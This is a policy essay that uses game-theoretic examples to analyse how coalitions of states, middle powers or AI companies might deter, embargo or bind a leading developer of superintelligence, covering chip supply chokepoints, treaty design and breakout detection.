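Extra coalition members make it more likely that at least one strike succeeds, but also that at least one member attacks a harmless project. In the table below, each state has a 30% chance of disabling a dangerous project and a 5% chance of attacking a harmless one by mistake. These chances are illustrative and independent.

| States able to strike | At least one disables a dangerous project, if all try | At least one attacks a harmless project |
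|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |

The figures in the last column are for a single assessment. If five states assess a harmless project once a year, and their errors each year are independent of those in earlier years, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within five years is 72%.

The figures for success may be too high, because each state has less reason to strike if others are already doing so. Suppose five states each expect to lose 51 from the leader's rise and would each lose 10 by striking. The first strike has a 30% chance of success, which is worth about 15 to the state that makes it. A second strike raises the chance by 21 percentage points, which is worth just under 11, so a second state strikes too. A third would add only 15 points, worth less than 8, so the other three states don't strike, and the chance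 of success is 51%. All five would strike out of self-interest only if each expected to lose about 139 from the leader's rise.

The states' chances may not be independent either. If all five rely on the same weak point and the leader repairs it, they all fail. In the extreme case, five states are no more likely to succeed than one. If they depend on a shared weak point half the time and act independently the other half, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57%. A failed attempt may also alert the leader and lower the chances of later attempts.

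Similarly, five states that rely on the same intelligence assessment attack by mistake 5% of the time, compared with 23% if they judge independently. But when the shared assessment is wrong, all five may attack at once, which has a chance of only about 3 in 10 million if they judge independently. A shared assessment can also miss a real danger that one of five separate agencies would have noticed.

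The coalition's members could assess projects separately but require several members to agree before anyone strikes. In the next table, each of five members recognises a dangerous project 70% of the time and mistakes a harmless one for dangerous 5% of the time.

| Members that must agree | Coalition recognises a dangerous project | Coalition misreads a harmless project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 23% |
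| 2 | 97% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 17% | almost never |

Requiring a second member to agree before the coalition acts prevents nine-tenths of the mistakes and misses few real dangers, while requiring unanimity would make the coalition nearly useless. The two-vote rule helps only if members follow it, and a state that believes its survival is at stake may not wait for a second vote.

### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

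A proposal called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy extends MAIM to many states and includes such a rule. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few closely monitored sites, far from cities, and supervise AI development there. If a member broke the rules, the organisation could restrict that member's access to advanced AI and, in serious cases, to computing power in general.

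Member states would also share an off-switch for the hardware, which a minority of perhaps 30% could use, although the proposal allows a higher threshold. In a coalition of five, 30% means two members, which on the figures above is a good compromise between missed dangers and mistaken shutdowns. The low threshold is meant to stop the leader from protecting a dangerous project with the votes of a few allies. It would also let a minority shut down a harmless project to extract concessions, and better intelligence would not prevent that.

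States with the means could still attack a site on their own as a last resort. This guards against a powerful member or faction taking over the organisation. But it brings back the danger that a single state could attack by mistake, now with weapons instead of a switch.

The organisation would be allowed to develop advanced AI itself, under joint control, once it considered this safe. The strategy's aim is therefore to cross the threshold jointly rather than to prevent anyone from crossing it. Joint control would ease the fear of domination, but not the fear of losing control of the AI.

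The off-switch works only on hardware whose owner has agreed to have it installed. Until the leader joins, the coalition has to rely on ordinary threats. Under the proposal, France, Britain and the European Union would begin by announcing early, and in deliberately general terms, what kinds of AI development they would regard as a threat. France and Britain can do this with more confidence than most states because they have nuclear weapons. A coalition without a nuclear member would have much less protection against retaliation.

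### Whether the thresholds are too vague

AI capability grows gradually, so a leader could advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is a distinct event, even a recursion could begin gradually, as people hand over the research to AI one part at a time.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not change anyone's behaviour, but they deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The grid's survival is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone. Delaney offers a closer comparison. No exact rule determines when a NATO country would shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia would probably send more if it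 were sure none would be shot down.

Ambiguity becomes harder to manage as the coalition grows. If any member can trigger a response, the leader has to stay below the lowest threshold in the coalition. Suppose the leader knows only that each member's threshold lies between 0 and 1 on a scale of capability, with every level equally likely. One state's threshold averages 0.5, but the lowest of five averages about 0.17. A cautious leader would therefore stop much earlier when facing five states, while a less cautious one could provoke an attack at a level that most of the coalition would have tolerated.

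A common threshold would solve this, and Hendrycks and Khoja recommend talks among several states to clarify where the lines are. If the talks fail, they expect the leader to learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has gone too far. This works only if the leader realises that its failures were caused by sabotage and guesses what provoked it. A coalition that hides its role to avoid retaliation also obscures this warning.

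David Abecassis of MIRI objects that a recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, so a threshold at its start would come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold if necessary. Who is right depends largely on how quickly the coalition can detect the recursion and respond.

### Hidden and hardened projects

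Deterrence also weakens if the leader can protect its project. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect security to improve as the stakes rise, partly because advanced projects could use their own AI systems to find and repair flaws. They also note that cyberattacks have seldom done severe, well-targeted damage, even in wars between capable states. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, the coalition would have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing.

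Hendrycks and Khoja think the leader cannot reach that position quickly or cheaply. Frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat, and they depend on fragile supply chains. Protecting all of this would take time and money that the leader could otherwise spend on research. Rivals would also see the construction and might take it as evidence of a plan to dominate them.

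A leader that plans to harden its project against sabotage could provoke the attack it wants to avoid. Suppose a rival state thinks the project has a 40% chance of being dangerous and will find out in a year, before any harm is done. A dangerous project would do the state 100 units of harm, and launching a strike would do it 15, whether or not the strike succeeds. If a strike now has a 50% chance of success, its average net benefit is 5 (half of the expected harm of 40, minus 15). If a strike would be just as likely to succeed next year, waiting has an average net benefit of 14, because the state would strike only if the project proved dangerous. But if hardening will cut the chance of success to 20%, the benefit of waiting falls to 2. The state then does better to strike now, even though the project has a 60% chance of being harmless.

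An agreement not to harden projects against sabotage would help prevent this. A project that hardened secretly or very quickly would undermine deterrence before rivals could react, but few projects of this size could do either today.

Over time, the coalition may have fewer large facilities to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread across many sites to eventually make very large data centres unnecessary. They conclude that deterrence would slow AI progress but not stop it for good. Barnett and Scher also worry that states might run out of ways to interfere as each side fixes the weaknesses that earlier attacks revealed.

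Delay could still be valuable if researchers use it to make AI safer. But rivals threatening one another would also want AI systems that are good at defeating an opponent, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that training for this could make the systems more inclined to seek power. They leave open whether deterrence would raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI, because states would probably build such systems anyway.

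### The risk of nuclear escalation

Data centres are part of a country's economy and increasingly of its armed forces, so the leader might see an attack on one as the start of a larger war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how such a conflict could start by mistake. A state wrongly concludes that its opponent is training the most advanced AI yet in a data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. The state fires missiles at the building, and the conflict escalates.

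They add that MAIM works only among governments that already believe in it. A leader that doesn't realise how threatening its project looks will not expect an attack and may take it for unprovoked aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja think that intelligence services already understand the stakes and that attitudes will change as the danger becomes clearer, and they point out that nuclear deterrence would have seemed absurd in 1930. But several governments would have to change their attitudes before the first serious attack, and a war could start if even one of them did so too late.

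Fear of nuclear war may stop the coalition from acting at all. Suppose an attack carries a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would be ten times as bad for the attacker as losing its independence. This risk alone accounts for the cost of 10 in the earlier example. At 2%, the cost is 20, so a state that expects to gain 15 from attacking won't attack. Each attack also endangers the other members, including those that opposed it, and five separate attacks at 1% each would create about a 5% chance of nuclear war.

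Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Agreed steps and better visibility would make this dangerous situation somewhat safer. This is a reasonable defence of the stabilising measures, but it doesn't show that threatening sabotage is safer than restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the higher nuclear risk, and regard cooperation as the more reliable way to reduce it.

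### When the prize is too large

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a leader might race even if it fully believed the threat, because it would lose its AI programme by stopping just as it would if the coalition attacked.

This is the case where F in the leader's condition is close to zero. If a strike would do no harm beyond stopping the project, the leader holds back only if the strike is certain to happen and to succeed. Otherwise, the coalition must threaten further harm, and the amount needed grows with the prize. Even if a strike is certain to happen and has an 83% chance of success, the leader must expect further harm worth 17% of the prize to be deterred. If the leader values dominance at a large share of everything its country will ever produce, the coalition may be unable to threaten that much harm without threatening a major war.

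Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the policy could be useful even against a leader that will not give up. Sabotage would slow the project, and so would guarding against it. A leader that knows which methods alarm its rivals most might choose safer ones. A leader that ignores repeated warnings would reveal its intentions, and other states could then justify stronger measures. These benefits are real, but most of them come from delaying the leader or learning about it, and the coalition would have to carry out its threats to get them. A coalition that counts on these benefits should plan for a long series of attacks and counterattacks instead of a stable peace.

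But a leader may not value dominance that highly. Delaney doubts that the American public prioritizes it, and thinks the United States could achieve most of its aims while China remains a major power. Rehman and colleagues also assume that a leader that stops gets nothing. If stopping brought the leader security and a share of the benefits of safer AI, it would have something to lose by continuing.

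### How the leader can lower the pressure

The leader can make an attack less likely by convincing its rivals that they have less to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that it can't, because no state would trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest think Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss this option too quickly. Rivals only need to trust the leader enough that an attack no longer seems worthwhile, even if they aren't certain it will behave well.

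In the first example, a state thought the leader was 80% likely to use a decisive advantage against it, and it was ready to strike. If the leader lowered that estimate to 50% and nothing else changed, L would fall from 51 to 32, and a strike would be worth slightly less than its cost of 10. Striking would be worthwhile only if the estimate stayed above 52%.

A coalition that is better able to strike poses a more convincing threat, but the leader also has to offer it more convincing guarantees. If five such states could attack together, with an 83% chance of success and a cost of 10 to each, the leader would have to bring their estimate below 19%.

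Promises alone are unlikely to achieve this. Patell and Guest adapt a model of Fearon's in which the leader is either restrained or aggressive and its rival doesn't know which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive leader therefore wants to look restrained until it is too strong to stop.

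For this reason, the leader can't prove its good intentions by spending money. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leader 30, and an aggressive leader would gain 100 from using its advantage. A restrained leader would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 130, because avoiding the war would also preserve the 100 it could gain, so it can match anything a restrained leader would spend. A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its word could distinguish the two if it were larger than 100.

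The table below compares the main kinds of signal that Patell and Guest discuss.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A promise that is costly to break | A public vow to respect other states' sovereignty | A dominant state may no longer care about its reputation |
| A cost that the leader pays in any case | Heavy spending on AI that follows rules | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
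| A deposit that the leader forfeits if it attacks | Chips held in another country | The deposit may be small compared with the gains from dominance |
| A step that makes an attack impossible | AI systems or weapons that cannot take part in a first strike | Hard to build and even harder for rivals to verify |

Chips would make a practical deposit. The leader could house many of them in a country it doesn't control and still use them remotely. If it attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive leader might try to take them back by force, but it would have to attack its victim and the host at the same time. Coalition members that hosted the chips would gain some protection and a better view of the leader's computing power. The deposit would have to grow as AI made the leader richer.

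Even a sincere leader can change its mind, or lose office to someone less restrained. Regular diplomacy helps rivals notice such a change, and laws that require a legislature's approval before a first strike make it harder for one person to act on it. Some reassurances could alarm the states they are meant to calm. A new rule for AI-designed weapons, for instance, might lead them to think the leader is close to having some. But the guarantees may only need to hold until other states catch up or find another way to protect themselves.

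A state that trusts the leader's intentions may still attack because it fears an accident. Suppose a state trusts the leader completely, but thinks the leader is 80% likely to build superintelligence and considers a loss of control as bad as being conquered. Suppose also that a strike has a 30% chance of success and that the state would lose 10 by striking, on a scale where being conquered is a loss of 100. It would strike if it thought the system was more than 42% likely to escape control. If five states could attack together, 15% would be enough. To reassure them, the leader would have to show that its system was safe, or stop before building it.

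## Which states must join, and whether they will

If the leader will do neither, a coalition can still try to cut off the hardware the project needs. A member is pivotal if the coalition cannot block the leader without it. In an embargo, this depends on what a state makes and how long the leader would take to replace those products, so the Netherlands can matter more than much larger economies.

### Who supplies the hardware

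American companies design most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia's chips alone provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. According to MIRI, TSMC makes nearly all of the leading chips in only a couple of plants. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and feeds data to the processor fast enough to avoid delays. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market.

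A few countries share most of the other stages. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the US share of the chipmaking equipment market at 47%, Japan's at 26% and the European Union's at 18%, a total of 91%. Japan makes about 90% of the world's silicon wafers, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*. China makes roughly half of all circuit boards, and *Chained to China* (2025), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that losing this supply would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors.

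A large market share gives a supplier leverage only if its customers can't soon find or build a substitute. Singapore has 98% of the market for integrated assembly tools, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, but that figure doesn't show how long another country would need to copy the tools. The table below estimates how long each superpower would take to replace the most important inputs. The estimates for China draw on published forecasts, but those for the United States are rough guesses because no one has ever cut off its supply.

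| Input | Main source | Time for the United States to replace it | Time for China to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chip manufacturing | Taiwan, over 90% | Several years, starting from one working TSMC plant in Arizona | Until after 2030 |
| EUV machines | The Netherlands, 100% | Perhaps a decade, though existing machines would keep running | Until 2030 or later |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and the United States | A few years, with Micron covering part of the need | Until about 2030 or later |
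| Cloud computing | Five American firms, which own 71% of AI compute | None, because the suppliers are American | Several years to build as much as Chinese firms rent abroad |

China's experience shows how an embargo works in practice. Washington began pressing the Netherlands to withhold EUV machines from China in 2018. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that Beijing wants working chips from a Chinese prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* quotes ASML's chief executive as saying China would need "many, many years". Chinese engineers still can't match the optics made by Germany's Carl Zeiss. If 2030 is right, China will have gone about twelve years without the machine.

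The embargo on chips and memory has leaked more. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpiles in 2026. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei this year and should still have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

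The United States has barely begun to replace Taiwan's chip production. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* welcomes the first working plant at TSMC's Arizona site but says the site is still far from being able to substitute for Taiwanese production. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* found that the United States would generally have no good options after losing Taiwan's output unless it had already invested in factories elsewhere.

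An embargo would also leave the United States with the chips it already has, and so with its advantage of about 2.6 to 1 in installed compute. The United States could retaliate by withholding its chip designs and design software, and then nobody would get many leading chips. A coalition that wanted to overtake the United States would gain little from that standoff, but one that wanted to stop the threshold from being crossed might welcome it, as long as the installed chips were too few to reach the threshold.

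Only Taiwan could stop the flow of new chips quickly. If ASML stopped deliveries, TSMC could keep using the machines it has, and if South Korea stopped selling memory, Micron could still supply some. But AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places Taiwan in the American sphere of influence, because Taiwan relies on the United States for protection against China and TSMC relies on equipment from America and its allies. Taiwan may therefore be the state least able to join a coalition against the United States, even though the coalition would need it most. China is an easier target than the United States, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply.

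### When five could join and three are enough

A state may stay out because it fears the coalition's strongest partner, or because it hopes others will stop the leader without it. Suppose any three of five states could block the leader. Each state that joins bears a cost c, such as lost trade. If at least three join, all five get a benefit b, because stopping the leader also protects the states that stayed out. Economists call this a threshold public good.

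A state that joins alone bears c and achieves nothing, so "nobody joins" is a Nash equilibrium. If exactly three join and b is larger than c, each member is pivotal, so leaving would avoid c but lose b. The two outsiders get b anyway, so they have no reason to join. "Exactly three join" is therefore an equilibrium too. A coalition of four or five is unstable, because any one member could leave, avoid c and still get b.

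There are ten possible groups of three, and every state would prefer a group that leaves it out. If the states can't agree on who joins, each may in effect join at random with probability p. Joining makes a difference only if exactly two of the other four join, which has a probability of 6p²(1 − p)². For a state to be willing to leave the choice to chance, joining and staying out must be equally good, so

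c/b = 6p²(1 − p)²

The right side is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.375. An equilibrium in which states join at random therefore exists only if c/b is at most 0.375.

If c/b is 0.2, there are two such equilibria. In one, each state joins with 24% probability, and the coalition reaches three members 9% of the time. In the other, each joins with 76% probability, and the coalition succeeds 91% of the time. Costs and benefits are the same in both, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the others to do. If c/b is 0.5, states that can't coordinate all stay out, even though three of them would each be better off if all three joined.

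### Threats and side payments

The leader will try to raise these costs. If c/b is 0.2 and the leader threatens tariffs that would cost each member another 20% of b, c/b rises to 0.4. That is above the limit, so states joining at random would no longer form a coalition.

A smaller threat may be enough if it is concentrated on one state. In a coalition of exactly three, a member with c/b of 0.2 leaves if the threatened loss is larger than 80% of b. If its partners compensate it, the three can absorb a loss of 2.4 times b before the coalition stops being worthwhile. Agreements to share the losses from retaliation therefore make the threat needed to break a small coalition up to three times as large.

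The leader can also pay members to leave. If stopping the leader takes three members, a coalition of exactly three fails when one accepts, while a coalition of five fails only when three do. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder's *Buying Supermajorities* (1996) uses this logic to explain why someone buying votes in a legislature may pay for more than a bare majority. The extra votes can lower the total cost, because a rival then has to buy several votes to break the majority instead of one.

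Suppose the leader would spend up to $30 billion to break the coalition. The organiser then needs to reward members by more than it costs them to join, so that paying enough of them to leave would cost the leader at least $30 billion.

| Members, when three are needed | Members the leader must buy | Reward needed for each member | Organiser's total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $30 billion | $90 billion |
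| 4 | 2 | $15 billion | $60 billion |
| 5 | 3 | $10 billion | $50 billion |

The leader can get around this defence with a scheme that Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) describes for committees and legislatures. The leader promises each of the five members full compensation if its departure is decisive and a token payment if it isn't. Each member is then better off leaving, whatever the others do. All five leave, so no single departure is decisive, and the leader makes only five token payments. A penalty for leaving would help the coalition, because each token payment would then have to cover it.

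Extra members also protect a coalition only if they can replace one that leaves. Adding Canada and Australia to an embargo would not make up for losing Taiwan. An organiser would have to reward or protect Taiwan separately, and spend nearly as much doing so as the leader would pay Taiwan to leave.

### Treaties that states keep out of self-interest

No court can force a powerful state to keep a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore studied treaties that would last without a court because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that such a treaty can attract many members only when full cooperation would add little to what states achieve on their own.

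In a simple version with 20 states, each state that shows restraint loses 1 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of v. If v is 0.06, restraint is worthwhile for members only if at least 17 join (17 × 0.06 = 1.02), so 17 join. Even if all 20 joined, each would gain only 0.2. If v is 0.6, two members are enough to make restraint worthwhile for them, so the other 18 stay out and still benefit. Each state would have gained 11 if all 20 had joined.

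A dangerous threshold changes this, because even a small shortfall in cooperation can be disastrous. Barrett showed in later work on climate catastrophes that a treaty can hold if states know where the threshold is, since each then sees that its own restraint is decisive. If they are unsure, they are again tempted to leave the work to others. Nobody knows where the threshold for AI lies, so a state can always tell itself that one more year of development will do no harm.

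A minimum-participation clause delays a treaty's obligations until enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required ratification by eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it covered. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

Such a clause would help in the five-state example. If members pay c only once three have joined, a state no longer risks paying for a failed coalition. The condition for joining at random becomes

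c/b = (chance that exactly two of the other four join) / (chance that at least two do)

For any c below b, some value of p satisfies this. When c/b is 0.5, each state has a 54% chance of joining and the coalition succeeds 57% of the time, whereas without the clause it would never form. When c/b is 0.2, the chance of success is about 91%.

The drafters could instead require all five states to join. No state could then enjoy the benefit without joining, so each would do best to join. But the treaty would fail if any one member left, so the leader could wreck it by buying off a single state. A clause strict enough to stop free-riding therefore removes the protection of having more members than the treaty needs.

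### A treaty of middle powers

Conjecture, an AI company in London, has proposed a treaty for middle powers, meaning states with significant economic or military power but little chance of leading in AI. Its members would try to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, without waiting for the United States or China to agree.

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines, members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the outsider's AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Acting together is meant to spread the dominant developer's retaliation across all members.

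The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have well over 20% of world output but only about 9% of world population, so they would need India, or several countries the size of Brazil and Indonesia, to meet the population requirement. Chipmaking doesn't count toward either threshold, so the treaty could take effect without Taiwan. These low thresholds let states show their willingness early, before they have enough leverage to provoke a superpower, but they don't guarantee that the states will ever have enough.

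Conjecture calls the main alternative the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that its patron wins the race, avoids a major war, keeps control of its AI and respects its ally's sovereignty. If a state puts these chances at 60%, 80%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, the wager has a 27% chance of succeeding.

If the state values its independence at 100 and expects a successful treaty to secure it, the treaty is worth 73 more than the wager. At a joining cost of 10, c/b is 0.14, well within the limit for states that can't coordinate. A state that gives the wager an 80% chance gains only 20 from the treaty, so c/b is 0.5 and it stays out unless it knows it is pivotal. Middle powers that trust their patron are therefore less likely to join, and several of the states with the most important factories have relied on Washington for decades.

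A critic objects that the treaty spreads retaliation on paper, but the United States can press members one at a time and make early defection attractive. Conjecture's side accepts the point and suggests very heavy penalties for defectors. It also says members would need to believe deeply in the danger, including that of permanent domination by a superpower.

Heavy penalties can also keep states from joining. Suppose a state gains 0.48 from membership and loses 0.20 by obeying the rules. Cheating secretly would avoid that loss and gain it another 0.35, minus 0.10 for hiding the breach. A cheating member has a 50% chance of being punished, and an honest one has a 6% chance of being punished by mistake. The penalty then has to be above 1.02 to deter cheating and below 4.67 to keep joining worthwhile. If the state gains only 0.25 from membership, as it might while the treaty is small, the upper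 limit falls to 0.83. That is below the 1.02 needed to deter cheating, so no penalty can do both.

The treaty may also come too late for trade measures to work. A government that thinks superintelligence is two to five years away might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at dominance, and the superpowers could build their own supply chains within several years. Conjecture expects the pressure to grow as more states join, until either superpower could hurt the other by joining and leaving it isolated. That could happen, but the superpower that joined would have to accept the treaty's limits on its own AI.

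### An agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition therefore needs both countries, and no number of other members could replace either.

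The proposed agreement's Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China and decide unanimously, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The unanimity rule gives each superpower a veto, which protects it from the other and from smaller members but also lets it block action against its own project.

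MIRI argues that the rest of the world need not join, because an outsider cut off by the superpowers and their close allies could not assemble enough hardware to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and it could not rent chips from the coalition. Members could concentrate on the few outsiders that still worried them, starting with export controls and disrupting an outsider's AI project only if everything else failed.

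This argument is convincing for countries with few chips, but not yet for everyone else. The compute outside the United States and China is roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used in December 2025. It is spread across many countries, and American companies probably own much of it, so no single outsider could easily use it all. MIRI itself calls it vital that every country with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

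Better methods for developing AI would also weaken a coalition that controls only hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an outsider with 1% of the computation used for today's best model could match that model in a little over four years. They therefore want to ban the relevant research too, and point out that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Members would also have to stop their citizens from funding, teaching or joining such work abroad. If researchers emigrated anyway, a small programme outside the agreement could become much more dangerous.

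Some states with no plans to build superintelligence would still have reasons to stay out. The cost of monitoring outsiders would be hardest on small countries with small intelligence services. Companies outside the agreement could undercut those that bear its costs, so firms might lobby their governments against joining. MIRI proposes letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for safe applications, having rich members pay for early monitoring, and banning AI services from outside the coalition. Only members would get these benefits, which gives states a reason to join rather than leave the work to others.

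Members could leave, but only with 12 months' notice. During that year, a departing state would have to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and it would remain subject to action against its projects after leaving. These terms reduce what a state could gain by leaving, but only if the remaining members can enforce them. If the United States left, the others would be trying to enforce them against the country with most of the world's compute, and the amount of warning they had would be critical.

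Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as secure communication channels and notice of major training runs. Conjecture's treaty could complement their agreement, since it was designed partly to press states into a verification scheme like MIRI's. Middle powers can penalize a superpower that stays out, but only the superpowers can directly stop most of the dangerous development.

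### Why middle powers might prefer access

Some researchers think that middle powers should use their leverage to share in the leader's success. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, but it thinks China's chances are uncertain enough that the United States needs its allies. It argues that those allies should help the United States and demand continued access to frontier AI and military technology in return. To make the demand credible, they must be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refuses.

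Forethought argues for access partly on economic grounds. AI needs factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands to create value, and most of those are outside the United States. If competition among AI companies keeps prices down, countries that use AI could keep much of the gain. They could also offer sites for data centres and invest in the leading companies. Much later, they could demand the means to disable American data centres if the United States cut off their access.

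*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* recommends deals with AI companies instead of with the US government. A country would quickly build data centres and offer their capacity to American firms in exchange for the right to buy any model sold on the American market. The firms would then have a commercial reason to resist if Washington tried to end foreign access.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national AI strategies that stop short of full independence. One option is to align openly with a superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it exchanged capital, energy and land for American technology. Chatham House warns that this strategy depends on the superpower remaining willing and able to provide access. Another option is to specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have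 done. States that pool their resources are harder to isolate, though even a bloc as large as the European Union still depends heavily on American cloud services.

These plans require less of a middle power than an embargo does, and they benefit it even if other states do nothing, so they make a blocking coalition harder to form. If the United States offered the Netherlands or South Korea guaranteed access, the offer would work like a side payment to a pivotal member. Threatening to supply China could push the United States to share, but carrying out the threat would strengthen another contender to cross the threshold.

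Access also loses its value as leverage once the leader no longer needs foreign chips. Forethought therefore adds a second stage in which middle powers insist that any American superintelligence be built to refuse orders to crush them. It accepts that this would be very hard to verify and might require people to permanently hand political and military power to AI. Neither stage stops the leader from crossing the threshold. Middle powers that mainly fear domination could reasonably choose this plan, but it would do much less for those that mainly fear an uncontrolled AI. Forethought does want middle powers to demand a pause if they see the United States heading for total dominance, though it expects that the United States might refuse.

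### Companies as members

If the leader is a company, its rivals can form a coalition without a treaty. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment. ANI also reported that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI posted "Dario is right", an endorsement that did not commit SpaceXAI to anything.

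Anthropic and OpenAI account for just under half of the compute that the five leading American developers used in December 2025. Their pledges don't slow either company down, but evaluators inside both would make it easier for each to check whether the other kept a later promise to slow down. Accepting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, which may be why one company was willing to go first and another to follow within days.

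A real slowdown would need more members. If two developers paused and the other three kept going, the pause would probably last only until one of those three caught up. All five would therefore have to take part, and any one of them could prevent a lasting pause by refusing. If each independently had an 80% chance of matching the others, all five would do so only about 33% of the time. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

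If each company pledged to pause only if the others made the same pledge, none would risk pausing alone. A minimum-participation clause does much the same for states. A single American law could also bind all five developers, an option that states lack, but it would not bind their Chinese competitors. Scher and colleagues put the nearest of these about six months behind.

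## How long a coalition has to detect and respond

An agreement that binds the leader protects the coalition only if its members would notice a breach and respond in time. A breakout is a secret advance by an actor that has agreed to pause, and the response window is the time left to respond to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) links this window to the growth of computing power. Its model has two countries, a leader and a follower, so it treats a coalition as one actor.

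### How long a follower needs to catch up

A follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, at speed a, and it picks up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, so it is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the follower gets closer. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower catches up after this many months:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

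Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the follower is six months behind, keeps pace until the leader halts, and then takes twelve months to catch up. Those figures imply a u of about 3.9 and a δ of about 0.133. If the gap is 100 units, the follower at first gains about 13 units a month from diffusion and 3 from its own research. Catching up takes twelve months, rather than the six it would take at that initial rate, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. After six months, 31 units remain and diffusion adds only about 4 units a month.

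The twelve months is an assumption. Gan takes both the lag and the catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and calculates from them that about 80% of the follower's initial progress must come from diffusion. With the same catch-up time, the share would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag. Scher and colleagues' estimate that an American pause would gain six months may therefore be too low, but only if Chinese developers depend this heavily on American methods.

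Gan doesn't model a merger of followers, but the formula can be used to estimate the effect of one. If a coalition doubled its research speed, u would fall to about 1.96 and the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2. Gan assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so four equal followers would have to pool their chips to double their speed. Two would need about 10 months to catch up. Pooling saves so little time because most of the followers' progress comes from the leader.

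The faster a coalition can catch up, the less time the leader has to respond if the coalition cheats. Pooling chips before an agreement could therefore make the leader less willing to sign.

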